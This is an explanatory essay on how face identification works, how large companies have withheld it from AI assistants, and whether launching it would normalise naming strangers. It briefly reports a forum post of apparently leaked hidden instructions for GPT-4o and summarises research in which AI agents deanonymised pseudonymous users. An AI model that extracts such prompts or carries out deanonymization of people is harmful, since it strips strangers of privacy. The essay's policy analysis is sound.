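# Would face identification in mainstream AI assistants make identifying strangers normal?

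## How face identification works and what the normalization argument claims

Face identification means finding out who an unknown person is from an image of their face. Police forces use it to name suspects, and a few websites offer it to the public. General-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can answer questions about pictures as well as text, but the large developers have mostly kept face identification out of them. Someone who uploads a photo of a stranger and asks for a name will usually get a refusal or a description of the stranger's clothes.

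People disagree about whether this restraint does any good. Some think the refusal mostly inconveniences the user, since anyone who badly wants the name can look elsewhere. The normalization argument against that view is that a launch by a company with hundreds of millions of users would make naming strangers seem ordinary, that the law would then protect people less, and that the smaller companies already in the business would have an easier time. Judging this argument takes some knowledge of the technology, because assistants and face search services identify people from their faces in quite different ways.

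### Searching a gallery

A face search service first builds a gallery of known faces. When a user supplies a photo, software finds the face in it and crops it. A neural network called an encoder then turns the crop into a list of numbers, typically a few hundred of them. Developers train the encoder to produce similar lists for photos of the same person and dissimilar lists for photos of different people. The service compares the new list with the stored list for each face in the gallery and computes a similarity score, often the cosine of the angle between the two lists treated as vectors. It returns the gallery faces whose scores pass a threshold, best match first.

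The numerical representation of a face contains no name, so the service gets the name from whatever it stored beside the matching picture. The Information & Privacy Commissioner for BC describes Clearview AI's process in *Order P21-08*. The company scrapes faces and associated data from public web pages and makes a numerical representation of each image. When a customer uploads a photo, it lists the matching images with their metadata. That metadata includes web addresses and profile names, according to *Decision of the UK Information Commissioner's Office Tribunal on Clearview AI* (2025), a note by the law firm Faegre Drinker on a British case.

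Face verification uses the same encoder to check whether a face belongs to one claimed person, as when a phone unlocks, so it needs only one comparison. Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) explains that engineers call this one-to-one matching and call identification one-to-many. NIST is the US standards institute that tests face recognition algorithms.

The difference matters because wrong matches increase with the size of the gallery. A search produces about *f* × *N* wrong matches, where *f* is the chance that two different people's faces wrongly match and *N* is the number of faces in the gallery. NIST's verification tests set the threshold so that *f* is one in a million or one in 100,000, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*. At one in a million, a phone's face unlock is very secure,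 but the same setting would return about a dozen wrong people on every search of a gallery of 12 million.

An older NIST report describes two ways operators can deal with this. They can raise the threshold until the list of candidates is very short and a wrong one is unlikely, though this misses some true matches. Or they can accept a longer list and have trained people review it. The algorithms are accurate enough to make either approach worthwhile. NIST reported in 2019 that, with good portrait photos and a gallery of 12 million, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first only about 0.1% of the time. However, for at least 5% of images, the right person came first with a score so weak that only human judgement could separate true matches from false ones.

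Those figures do not apply to a snapshot of someone on a train. The largest gallery in NIST's tests was still 12 million in 2026, according to a vendor's announcement of its own results (IDEMIA Public Security, 2026). Clearview's gallery holds several thousand times as many pictures, many of them far below portrait quality.

### Naming from memory or from context

A vision-language model, the kind of AI model that lets an assistant discuss pictures, has no gallery of known faces to search. Its training data contains many images with text attached, and when the same face appears often enough beside the same name, the model can learn the pairing. It is therefore much better at identifying celebrities than other people, whom it identifies poorly. *MERLOT Reserve* (2022) tested a model that had been trained on names only through video subtitles. The model picked the right celebrity from 120 options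 less than 11% of the time, succeeding only with celebrities such as Oprah Winfrey and LeBron James, while CLIP, which was trained on captioned web images, did well across the whole set. Fame has a similar effect in image generators. *NAMESAKES* (2026) reports moderate correlations (0.36 to 0.53, depending on the model) between a person's fame and how well the model has memorised their appearance.

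In *LLMs identify people*, the programmer Max Woolf, writing as minimaxir (2025), reports a small test that shows the limits of this memory. Woolf sent photographs to six models. Four named Barack Obama, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined to. None named Woolf, whose picture had been a social media profile photo since 2018 and comes up in an image search for the name, so a face search service would easily identify Woolf.

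Woolf also tried a film poster released after Gemini's training data ended. Gemini named all four actors, while Meta's Llama went by the title and named actors from an earlier film in the series. The studio had announced the new cast about a year before, so Gemini may have identified them from their faces, from the costumes together with news stories in its training data, or from both. The test cannot show which. When an assistant appears to identify a face, it may often be inferring who the person is from context, such as a caption, a uniform or a name badge.

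Rules against naming people often leave this route open. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Consuming more tokens than expected for image*, a user posted what appear to be the company's hidden instructions for GPT-4o, which forbid naming real people in images, even famous ones, but allow the model to transcribe text. An assistant that can search the web can go further with such clues. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), researchers gave AI agents a description of a person drawn from pseudonymous posts, with names and handles removed, and had them look for the person online. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) cites a result for this type of attack in which agents, without using faces, linked up to 55% of profiles on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn identities, with 90% of the links correct.

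Vision-language models have also been weak at matching two faces. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested whether models could tell if two photos showed the same person, a task on which guessing scores 50%. The best general model averaged 81% across six test sets, compared with 97% for a dedicated face recognition model. When the two photos were taken 30 years apart, the figures were 66% and 98%. The study excluded commercial models because of licence terms, so its results are weak evidence about the best assistants of late 2026.

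For a large developer, naming strangers is more a product decision than a research problem. The assistant's own skill at identifying faces may not matter much, since a developer can attach a face encoder and a gallery of known faces. *Parametric Multimodal User Memory* (2026) describes a system in which a dedicated encoder recognises the face and an unmodified language model reads off the stored identity. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the phone app for Meta's smart glasses contained code for a face identification feature, internally named NameTag, which Meta removed a day after WIRED found it.

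Refusal also depends on training. GPT-4V, the 2023 model that brought image input to ChatGPT, refused more than 98% of requests to identify people in OpenAI's internal tests, according to the company's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). Other models have had less of this training. In *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) invented 40 people, gave each of them photos and documents, and tested whether models could link the pieces. GPT-5 refused about 45% of these tasks but was right on 91% of those it answered. Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that anyone can download, refused about 0.5% and scored 87% overall. The test supplied all the evidence in the prompt, so it measures how well a model can use a very small gallery provided by a user, not how well it can find an unknown person among billions.

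### Clearview AI and PimEyes

Clearview AI is an American company that sells face search mainly to police and other government agencies. The company says its gallery holds more than 70 billion public images (Biometric Update, *Clearview AI*). *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) reports that it has also built a prototype that could automatically research a matched person's online identity, background and associates. The British data protection regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022, and the company was still contesting the fine in October 2026 (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

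PimEyes is a website that offers face search to the general public. A user uploads a photo and gets back pictures of similar faces, with links to the pages they came from. The user usually has to find the person's name on one of those pages. PimEyes is more relevant than Clearview to an ordinary person curious about a stranger, because Clearview does not take such customers.

### The marginal risk argument

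Critics of the assistants' refusals have a strong case based on marginal risk, which is the harm a product adds to what people could already do without it. A stalker who has a photo of a woman from a bar can already upload it to PimEyes. If ChatGPT refuses to identify her, she is no safer, because the stalker runs the search on another website a few minutes later. Refusing also hurts people with good reasons to ask. Blind testers of an early GPT-4V product repeatedly told its makers that they wanted to know about the faces of people they met, which sighted people learn by looking. OpenAI wrote that it hoped someday to find a way to let them identify people. If refusing hurts these users and protects almost nobody, the developer should stop doing it.

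The marginal risk argument works only if a comparable substitute already exists. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* reported that in 2023 GPT-4's image features could name public figures but did not match faces to pictures across the internet the way Clearview's and PimEyes's tools do. Letting an assistant name senators from memory would add almost nothing to what a reverse image search provides. Letting it search faces across the internet would create another tool like PimEyes, and the argument would then depend on PimEyes being available, affordable and about as good.

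The argument that refusing is pointless because a determined person can use PimEyes also applies only to determined people. Many others would never seek out a face search website, pay for it and sift through its results, but would ask an assistant already open on their phone, or in their glasses, who someone across the room was. A refusal can stop them from identifying that person. How many such people there are, and how much harm idle curiosity does, are open questions that the existence of PimEyes does not settle.

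### The normalization argument

The normalization argument is consistent with all of the above about the stalker. Let *D* be the harm that people do through the new product and would not otherwise have done. Let *N* be the harm from the normalization effect, which is the change in norms, law and the standing of other services that a mainstream launch would cause. The total harm from launching is *D* + *N*. The marginal risk argument gives reasons to think that *D* is small but does not address *N*. In the premises below, the "subject" is the person whose face someone identifies.

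1. Restraint by large developers helps sustain a norm against identifying strangers.
2. A launch by one of them would change what people think is common (the descriptive norm) and what they think others approve of (the injunctive norm).
3. Law and regulators would follow, and would protect subjects less than they do now.
4. Face search services such as PimEyes and Clearview would lose the stigma that now attaches to them and would face less legal pressure.
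5. The resulting harm is large enough to outweigh the benefits of the product.

Premises 1 to 4 are empirical claims that one thing causes another, and each could be false. The restraint in premise 1 does exist. Anthropic tells developers that Claude will refuse to name people in images, and Amazon's *Image understanding limitations* page has the same rule for the company's Nova models. But the restraint may result from the norm and do little to sustain it. In 2023 an OpenAI policy researcher, Sandhini Agarwal, said the company wanted "a two-way conversation with the public" about such features, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, and Biometric Update reported that OpenAI was also worried about laws requiring consent for biometric data. A company that holds back because the public and the law already object is following a norm, but premise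 1 also requires that its restraint help sustain that norm.

Premise 5 is a value judgement, so two people could agree on every fact in premises 1 to 4 and still disagree about it. Evidence can narrow the disagreement, for instance by showing how often people misuse such a tool and what happens to the people identified. But it can't settle how to weigh a blind person's wish to know who has walked in against a stranger's wish to stay anonymous.

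The argument can succeed in part even if some of its four empirical premises are false. People could learn from a launch that naming strangers is common even if they had never noticed the earlier restraint, so premise 2 can be true without premise 1. Investors and partners might become more favorable to PimEyes while the statutes stayed the same, which would make half of premise 4 true without premise 3. In such cases, there would be a smaller *N* to weigh against the same benefits. The argument would look fragile if it needed all four premises. If each had, for illustration, a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, all four together would have a chance of about 24%.

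Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three effects as one: more users, changed norms and changed law. If a developer launched face identification and withdrew it after a year, searches through the product, which belong to *D*, would stop at once. Some users might have got used to looking up strangers and move to PimEyes, and people who never used the product might have stopped finding the practice creepy. That would be a change in norms, and nobody knows in advance how long it would last. If a legislature had relaxed a consent rule during the year, the relaxed rule would stay in force until somebody repealed it.

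Changes in usage, norms and law also need different evidence. Usage figures can show that a launch led to more searches, but not that anyone's idea of acceptable behaviour changed. Even a survey that found users comfortable with the product would prove little, since the people who minded least would have been the first to sign up. A change in norms would have to show up among people who don't use the product, compared with what they thought before. Law can change independently of norms. A legislature may loosen a rule under lobbying while most voters dislike the practice, or tighten one because a launch alarmed them.

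## How large companies came to hold face identification back

Premise 1 of the normalization argument is that restraint by large developers helps sustain a norm against identifying strangers. This can be checked against what the companies did. The record begins around 2010, more than ten years before assistants could interpret a photo, and the early part mostly concerns Google.

### Google builds a face search and withholds it

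By 2010, Google's photo-sharing service, Picasa, could suggest which pictures in a user's own albums showed the same face. That year Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, told the *Financial Times* that the company was holding back a more ambitious product, which would have let someone photograph a stranger and look them up on the web. ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms* linked the decision to the anger over Buzz, a Google social network that had made public whom its users emailed most.

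Hartmut Neven, who ran image recognition at Google, said in CNN's *Google making app that would identify people's faces* (2011) that Google could already match names to public photos on sites such as Facebook and Flickr. These efforts had often stalled, he said, because people inside the company worried about how privacy advocates would react. He said an established company had to be far more cautious than "a little startup that has nothing to lose". Neven also thought the public's fear was reasonable, and gave the example of a man who photographs a woman in a bar and learns her address. Google also worried about the law, and even employees who tested the technology had to give their consent on record.

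CNN reported that Google was now building an app that would identify only people who had opted in. Google disputed the story the same day, and PRIVACY Forum's *Google denies imminent launch of facial recognition app* (2011) relayed Google's statement that nothing had changed. This dispute is a reason for some caution about the app report, but Neven's explanation of why Google hesitated fits what Schmidt said before and afterwards.

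In May 2011 Schmidt, by then executive chairman, said that building a database of faces would cross "the creepy line" and predicted that some other company would do it, according to Newser's *Google* (2011). IAPP's *Schmidt* (2011) reported that he also feared popularizing the technology might lead governments to pass broad laws with unintended consequences. He was clearest at a technology conference on 31 May, where he said, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it." He added that, as far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop.

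In *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*, Simpson (2011) quoted those remarks with some scorn because Google had just bought Pittsburgh Pattern Recognition, a face recognition company. The purchase shows that Google was adding to its face recognition abilities while declining to launch their most controversial use. Google may not have meant to name strangers, since a photo service can use the same technology to sort family albums.

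The withheld system was also much weaker than today's face search services. Schmidt told an audience at the University of Minnesota that it could photograph a room and try to identify everyone in it, the Star Tribune reported. It had a 50% chance of naming a person who faced the camera and had at least 13 pictures online. A product that fails half the time is easier to give up than one that usually works, so Google's 2011 decision is only modest evidence of what a company would do now.

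### Consent rules that nobody had to follow

In October 2012, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, issued written advice on face recognition. They said a company should get a person's affirmative consent before identifying them from an anonymous image to someone who could not otherwise identify them. Social networks that recognized users' faces should give clear notice and an easy way to switch the feature off. The advice thus treated identifying a stranger as more serious than running a face recognition feature that users know about.

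The FTC voted 4–1 to release the report. It said it did not intend the recommendations that went beyond existing law as a template for enforcement. The ACLU's *FTC Weighs Face Recognition Technology* pointed out that the advice would bind a company only if the company promised one thing and did another.

In 2013, under pressure from Congress, Google announced that it would not approve face recognition apps for Glass, its early smart glasses. The new developer policy, quoted by The Next Web (2013), barred apps from using the camera or microphone to immediately present personal information identifying anyone but the user. The ban also affected apps that weren't meant to identify strangers. MIT Technology Review's *Google Irks Developers with Ruling on Facial-Recognition Apps* (2013) describes a medical app, put on hold by the ban, that let clinicians confirm a patient's identity from a set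 of patients already entered in the system and see the patient's allergies. Google worded the ban as temporary, saying it would not add face recognition to its products without strong privacy protections.

In February 2014, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, began talks that could have turned these separate decisions into a common rule, a voluntary code for companies using face recognition. After 16 months, all nine privacy and consumer groups that had taken part throughout walked out. They wanted companies to ask permission before identifying people in many settings. According to EFF's *Privacy Advocates Statement on NTIA Facial Recognition Process* (2015), the groups could not get the industry side to agree that consent was needed even in an extreme case, where a company that a person has never heard of tracks them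 down a public street and identifies them by name. EFF noted that Illinois, Texas and Europe already required companies to get consent.

The NTIA replied that the talks were making good progress, and a trade group's representative was still optimistic about reaching a code. Alvaro Bedoya, who directed a privacy center at Georgetown Law and joined the walkout, blamed the trade associations more than the companies they represented. In CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*, he said that most leading companies turned on face recognition only for customers who chose it, because of "state laws and just good business sense".

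The talks suggest that the industry had no shared rule, since its representatives refused to endorse one even for the clearest possible case. But the walkout is also some evidence that restraint by individual companies matters. The groups' joint statement called the trade associations' position "at odds with" what companies were already doing. Restraint by Google and Microsoft gave the critics a standard to hold the rest of the industry to, though it did not win them the argument.

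### The withdrawals of 2020 and 2021

In June 2020, as Americans protested against the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies announced limits on face recognition within four days. The companies gave up quite different things, though they are often grouped together.

IBM stopped offering general-purpose face recognition and analysis software (Axios, *IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, 2020). It also told The Verge that it would no longer develop or research the technology (Peters, *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology*, 2020).

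Amazon announced in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that it would pause police use of its software for one year but let organizations that search for trafficking victims and missing children keep using it. In 2021, it extended the pause until further notice, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021).

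Microsoft promised not to sell face recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law on it. The company gave up little at the time, since it had no such customers (Los Angeles Times, *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police*, 2020).

Amazon's pause later turned out to cover less than many people had assumed, or to be less strictly kept. Computer Weekly reported that a Justice Department inventory, which came to light in January 2024, listed the FBI as a user of Rekognition. In a British lawsuit, a former employee has also accused Amazon of selling the software to UK police. Amazon says it has kept its word and does not let police use the face comparison feature, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

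None of these decisions was about letting the public identify strangers. IBM's was the broadest, but in its letter to Congress the company cited concerns about mass surveillance and racial profiling, and Amazon and Microsoft restricted only the police. The episode is good evidence that large companies retreat from face recognition when the public is angry, but weak evidence that they shared a norm against identifying strangers. In Prothom Alo's *Microsoft won’t sell facial recognition tech to police*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that by retreating, responsible companies might simply cede the market to those unwilling to take a stand, and he called on Congress to act.

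Facebook's shutdown of its face recognition system in November 2021 affected far more people. The company stopped recognizing users in photos and deleted more than a billion face templates, the stored numerical representations of users' faces. It gave up a feature that more than a third of its daily users had opted into, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook to shut down facial recognition system and delete data* (2021). In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Pesenti (2021) attributed the decision to growing societal concerns and the lack of clear rules from regulators. By then, Facebook had agreed to pay $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit over photo tagging.

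The company told the public that it was moving towards "narrower forms of personal authentication" (quoted in Bryant, *Facebook to close its facial recognition system*). It would keep face verification but give up broad identification. But *Facebook, But Not Meta, Ends Face Recognition* (mjtsai, 2021) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who observed that Facebook was keeping DeepFace, its face recognition model. A company that has the model and its users' photos can make new templates. By 2026 the app for Meta's smart glasses contained the code for NameTag, so the retreat of 2021 was not permanent.

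### Clearview AI and the line that others would not cross

Schmidt's prediction that some company would cross the line came true when Clearview AI launched its app in 2017. The *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill revealed the company's work in January 2020 and later wrote a book about it, *Your Face Belongs to Us*. Hill argues that Clearview made "an ethical breakthrough, not a technological one". In Harvard Gazette's *How facial-recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023), she says technology companies "had all agreed" that nobody should build an app for identifying strangers from a photo. In a passage of the book quoted in C4DT's *Book Review*, Hill calls Clearview's move "ethical arbitrage" because Google and Facebook could have built the same thing but thought it too taboo to release.

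The remarks by Schmidt and Neven support the core of this account, but "agreed" is too strong if it suggests that companies made a commitment to one another. The NTIA talks were the obvious place to make one, and they ended with the trade associations refusing. The companies appear to have reached similar decisions separately.

The technology also mattered more than Hill's phrase suggests. Hill explains to Hendrix (2023), in *Your Face Belongs to Us*, that face recognition improved greatly between 2007 and 2017, partly because people had posted and tagged so many photos of themselves. In 2011 Google had a system that failed half the time, while police officers Hill interviewed said that Clearview's worked even on people who wore hats or looked away from the camera. Comparing large companies with Clearview is fairer for the years just before 2020, when Facebook had one of the world's largest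 collections of labelled faces and still used it mainly to help people tag their friends.

### What the assistants inherited

OpenAI faced a similar choice in 2023, when it was preparing to release GPT-4's image features. Biometric Update reported that the company was worried about consent laws and also feared that the model might invent a name or make inappropriate remarks about a person's gender or emotional state. The company's system card for the model also mentions privacy and bias. Microsoft, whose Bing chatbot used the same technology, automatically blurred faces in pictures users uploaded.

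OpenAI gave up less than Google or Facebook had, because GPT-4 could recognize prominent people but few others. In the company's own tests, the model refused 98% of the time. For public figures, OpenAI used photos of celebrities and members of Congress, whom the model might well have recognized. For private individuals, it used photos of employees, most of whom the model probably couldn't have named anyway, so refusing mainly prevented wrong guesses. OpenAI called its refusals about people "fairly broad but imperfect" and said it would refine them, which suggests the policy was provisional.

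Anthropic's and Amazon's published rules against naming people govern what a model does with a photo. They don't rule out a future face search product, and a company could keep the rule for its chatbot while adding a gallery of named faces to its glasses.

Independent tests show that refusal varies a great deal between models. *MMPB* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 23 models could learn about a particular person, pet or object and then answer questions about it. Each model received reference photos or a written description, labelled with a placeholder name, and then a new picture with a question, such as whether that person was in it. Models evaded up to 2,237 of the 7,501 queries about people, or about 30%. The true rate was probably higher, because the researchers counted only answers that matched well-known refusal phrases. They left out replies that merely described the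 picture, which became more common from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The scores show a similar pattern. With no intervening conversation, closed models, which their developers offer only as a service, scored slightly higher than open ones at recognizing animals (73% against 69%) and objects (79% against 76%), but lower at recognizing people (69% against 74%). Scores differed widely between individual models, but a general weakness in vision would not explain why closed models did worse only on people.

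Google has the longest record of withholding face identification, but Gemini was the only closed model family that did not give evasive answers. In Woolf's small test, Gemini also named film actors. Google seems to have held back more on searching for strangers than on recognizing famous or user-supplied faces.

The other surprise was InternVL2.5-78B, an open model that refused to recognize people. Kim and colleagues note that it was the only model in its family that the public could also use through a web chatbot, and suggest that extra safety filters may explain the refusals. If so, its developer became more careful when it offered the model to the public directly.

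The user in this test supplied the person's label, which makes the task much closer to recognizing a friend than to naming a stranger. The test also used models from 2024 and early 2025. Its 30% therefore can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 98% or with the 45% of tasks that GPT-5 refused in *MultiPriv*, and the three figures do not show a trend. Together they suggest that refusals are most reliable when a user only asks who someone is, and less reliable when the user provides material that connects the face to an identity.

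The models' explanations for refusing do not show why their developers wanted them to refuse. In one example from the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replied that it "cannot and should not identify" the person. This answer shows how Anthropic had trained the model, but Anthropic might have chosen that training out of concern for the people in the photos, on its lawyers' advice or for fear of bad publicity, and the model would have given the same answer in each case.

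### Norm, liability or reputation

These motives would lead companies to behave differently if the law became more permissive, for example if a legislature repealed a consent requirement or a court ruled that the requirement did not apply to photos on public web pages.

If fear of liability explains the restraint, companies should launch face identification fairly soon after the law changes, and first in the places where it changed. There is good evidence for this explanation, including that OpenAI cited consent laws directly. The Illinois biometric privacy law of 2008 requires consent before a company uses someone's faceprint and sets a penalty of $5,000, and Hill told Hendrix that it had been "crippling" for many technology companies. The owner of a gallery that included a million Illinois residents could owe $5 billion, at $5,000 per person.

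But liability doesn't explain the timing well. Facebook introduced photo tagging in Illinois despite the law and later paid to settle a lawsuit over it. Google withheld its face search everywhere, though it could have excluded only Illinois if that were its sole concern. In 2021 Facebook complained that regulators had provided too few clear rules, which would be odd if existing law had forced its decision.

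In 2011, Schmidt feared that a popular product would lead governments to pass new laws. Repealing an existing requirement would not remove that fear, and might strengthen it if the repeal was controversial.

Concern about reputation fits the dates better than the law does. Google held back after the Buzz scandal and banned face recognition on Glass when Congress was pressing it. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft acted during mass protests. Neven said that Google's projects had stalled over how privacy advocates might respond, and that a startup with nothing to lose could be bolder. If this explanation is right, a more permissive law would have little effect by itself. Large companies would wait for public opposition to ease, or for a competitor to launch and survive the criticism. They would then follow quickly, because the competitor would have shown that the damage to reputation was bearable.

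The remaining possibility is that the people running these companies thought naming strangers was wrong, or felt bound by what their peers thought. If so, the companies should keep holding back even if the law changes or a competitor launches successfully. Schmidt's "creepy line" and Neven's example of the woman in the bar suggest that some executives had moral reservations. However, such reservations did not lead the trade associations to accept a consent rule in 2015, and did not stop Meta from writing the code for NameTag. Of the three explanations, this is the least well supported as an independent cause.

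Even a company that holds back to protect its reputation is responding to a norm, because it fears criticism only if many people dislike what it plans to do. The record is therefore fairly strong evidence that public disapproval caused companies to hold back. Premise 1 also requires that the companies' restraint contribute to public disapproval, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Privacy groups used the leading companies' practice as a standard in 2015, and Hill could present Clearview as breaking a norm partly because Google and Facebook had declined to do the same thing. Nobody has measured whether either comparison changed what ordinary people thought.

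## How a product launch could change what people find acceptable

Large companies have held back from face identification partly because they expect the public to object. Premise 2 of the normalization argument is that a launch would weaken this objection by changing what people believe about one another. Those beliefs include the descriptive norm (what seems common) and the injunctive norm (what seems approved), which can differ. For example, office workers may believe that most of their colleagues take pens home and that most would disapprove of it if asked.

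Both differ from a personal attitude, which is someone's own opinion of the behaviour. A woman may hate strangers looking up her name and still conclude that everyone else has accepted it. Premise 2 would then be true of her even though her opinion had not changed, and she would probably complain less.

### Common, approved and familiar

If an assistant with hundreds of millions of users could name strangers, many people would presumably try it, but others would rarely see them do it. Diners notice when someone at the next table photographs a meal, but they wouldn't notice if his glasses quietly played a stranger's name in his ear. The public would learn how common the practice was mainly from advertising, news reports and friends, and from finding the feature on their own phones. This is one reason the size of the company matters. A new ChatGPT feature would be widely publicized, whereas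 PimEyes can gain many customers without most people hearing of it.

A launch could also make the practice look approved. Companies such as Google and Facebook held back face identification products for years because they feared criticism. If one of them went ahead, observers might reasonably infer that it no longer expected much criticism, or they might infer only that it expected to make money.

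Learning that a behaviour is common can by itself make people think others approve of it. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, ran six studies with a total of 2,671 participants. They described behaviours as common or uncommon and measured participants' beliefs about other people's approval, their own moral judgements and their intentions. Participants revised their beliefs about approval and their moral judgements. This is good evidence that how common people think a behaviour is affects how approved they think it is, but outside an experiment people would hear that millions were using a face search while also hearing critics attack it.

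Familiarity works differently, because people don't have to infer what others think. The philosopher Evan Selinger and Judy Rhee give the most direct account of it in *Normalizing Surveillance* (2021). They say that people who live with widespread surveillance typically come to view it favourably. If that effect is pervasive, they argue, it can reduce autonomy and help to start a slide towards less privacy and weaker civil liberties. Definitions of privacy and the norms that protect it have always changed, so privacy advocates have to explain why one more change should worry anybody. Selinger and Rhee point to the effect of familiarity and to AI, which they say makes automated, real-time monitoring far more dangerous than older surveillance.

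Selinger developed the idea further in *Privacy Nicks* (Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan, 2024), which separates two effects that people tend to blur together as "normalization". In "unexceptional habituation", people meet a surveillance system so often that they stop thinking about it. In "favorably disposed normalization", they come to see surveillance as acceptable or even desirable because they experience it routinely. Someone who has merely stopped noticing the cameras on a street may still object to them when a pollster asks, unlike someone who has come to like them.

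They suggest several psychological causes for the favourable kind. One is the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like something more after repeated exposure to it. Another is that normal things feel less bad. Someone who thinks using Facebook is wrong but normal may feel less uncomfortable about it than someone who thinks it is wrong and strange, and so have less reason to quit. They draw on experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe and the psychologist Adam Bear, in which making something more frequent could lead people to see it as more normal, not just more common. People may also rationalize, relieving their discomfort about doing something they have doubts about by deciding that it was fine all along.

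Most of these causes would affect the users of a face identification product more than the people it identifies. A user who looks up ten strangers a week gets plenty of exposure to the practice and has a motive to rationalize it. The strangers don't know they were looked up, so they can't get used to it. If a launch changed norms only through familiarity, users would probably become more accepting while non-users stayed about as hostile as before.

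Hartzog and colleagues write that questions remain about whether favourable normalization exists, how widespread it is, how deeply it affects people and how far it generalizes from one context to another. They find the idea "intuitively plausible" and note that academics and activists often warn of it. *Surveillance Normalization* (Sundquist, 2023), for instance, uses psychological findings to argue that Covid-19 controls and testing put the public at significant risk of becoming habituated to government surveillance in areas unrelated to health. Confirming that forecast would require measuring attitudes before and after the pandemic.

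Repetition doesn't always make people more tolerant, either. Daniel Effron and William Brady propose a model of how people respond to viral news of wrongdoing (abstract in Lewis (2025), *Normalizing*). In their model, hearing the same story repeatedly dulls people's emotional response, which can reduce their condemnation, but hearing it from many different sources sets off a competing process of reasoning. Stories about men using smart glasses to identify women might therefore make readers numb to the practice or harden them against it.

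### What people would lose

Losing a norm is not always bad. People once thought it rude to telephone a stranger without an introduction, and few now miss that rule. To explain what would be bad about losing the norm against naming strangers, we need to know what that norm protects. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers one explanation.

On this theory, privacy means that information moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from, not that it is secret or that people control their data. Nissenbaum describes each movement by five features: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a patient tells a doctor about a rash, and the doctor tells a specialist in confidence. If the doctor told the patient's employer, the information would be the same,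 but the recipient and the terms would be different, and the patient would have reason to complain.

Passengers on a train can see a woman's face, her friends know her name, and her employer has put her photo and job title on its website for clients. If a man sitting opposite runs a face search, he gets the name she gave to clients, without her knowledge or agreement. On Nissenbaum's account this breaches her privacy even though, as defenders of face search often point out, none of the information was secret. The norms of a train carriage allow other passengers to look at her, but not to learn who she is unless she introduces herself.

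She would lose the ability to be seen without being known, which people rely on when they visit a clinic, go to a bar alone or join a demonstration. The European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's national data protection authorities work together, describes a related effect of smart glasses. Its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) says that people who think someone may be recording them can change their behaviour, act less spontaneously and conform to what they think others will find more acceptable. It adds that using the glasses with face or voice recognition "raises unprecedented questions regarding societal choices". The chance of being named as well as filmed would presumably make people even more careful.

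Nissenbaum judges information flows by existing norms, which is an obvious weak point in her theory. If a launch changed the norms, naming a fellow passenger would fit them within a few years, and her theory would appear to offer no grounds for objection. She answers that a new practice that breaks settled norms is suspect by default, but its defenders can overcome the suspicion by showing that it serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting better than the old norm did. That test still applies after everyone has got used to the practice, so wide acceptance of face identification would not by itself show that the change was good.

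### What a Supreme Court ruling did to perceived norms

No large developer has yet given its assistant a face search for strangers, so evidence about the effect of a launch has to come from other cases in which a powerful institution publicly took a side. The closest evidence is in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (Tankard and Paluck, 2017), which reports two studies of the US Supreme Court's June 2015 ruling in favour of same-sex marriage.

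In one controlled experiment, researchers told some participants that a ruling in favour of same-sex marriage was likely. Compared with another group, these participants saw other Americans as more supportive of same-sex marriage and were more supportive themselves.

The other study followed 1,063 people through five rounds of questions before and after the real decision. Perceived support for same-sex marriage rose, but personal opinions about same-sex marriage and gay people did not change. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* describes the rise as sharp and immediate, and personal opinions as steady over about five months. The ABA Journal reported that liberals and conservatives shifted their perceptions by similar amounts.

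The study of the real ruling is stronger evidence about personal attitudes than the experiment is. Participants in an experiment hear one piece of news in isolation and answer questions soon afterwards, whereas the 1,063 people in the study heard about the ruling in the course of their daily lives. But everyone in the country learned of the ruling at about the same time, so the study had no comparison group that missed it. Some of the shift may have come from the celebrations and press coverage that followed rather than from the Court's authority. This is not a serious problem for predicting the effects of a product launch, because a launch would bring publicity too.

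The result supports the kind of claim premise 2 makes. An institution's decision changed what people believed about others within weeks, even where it didn't change anyone's own views. It is less clear how far the finding applies to a company. People may regard the Court as a good judge of where the country is heading, or at least as an institution with no product to sell. They know that OpenAI or Meta would profit from a face search, so they may give a launch less weight. Unlike a new feature, which only adds to what customers can do, a ruling changes what everyone may lawfully do.

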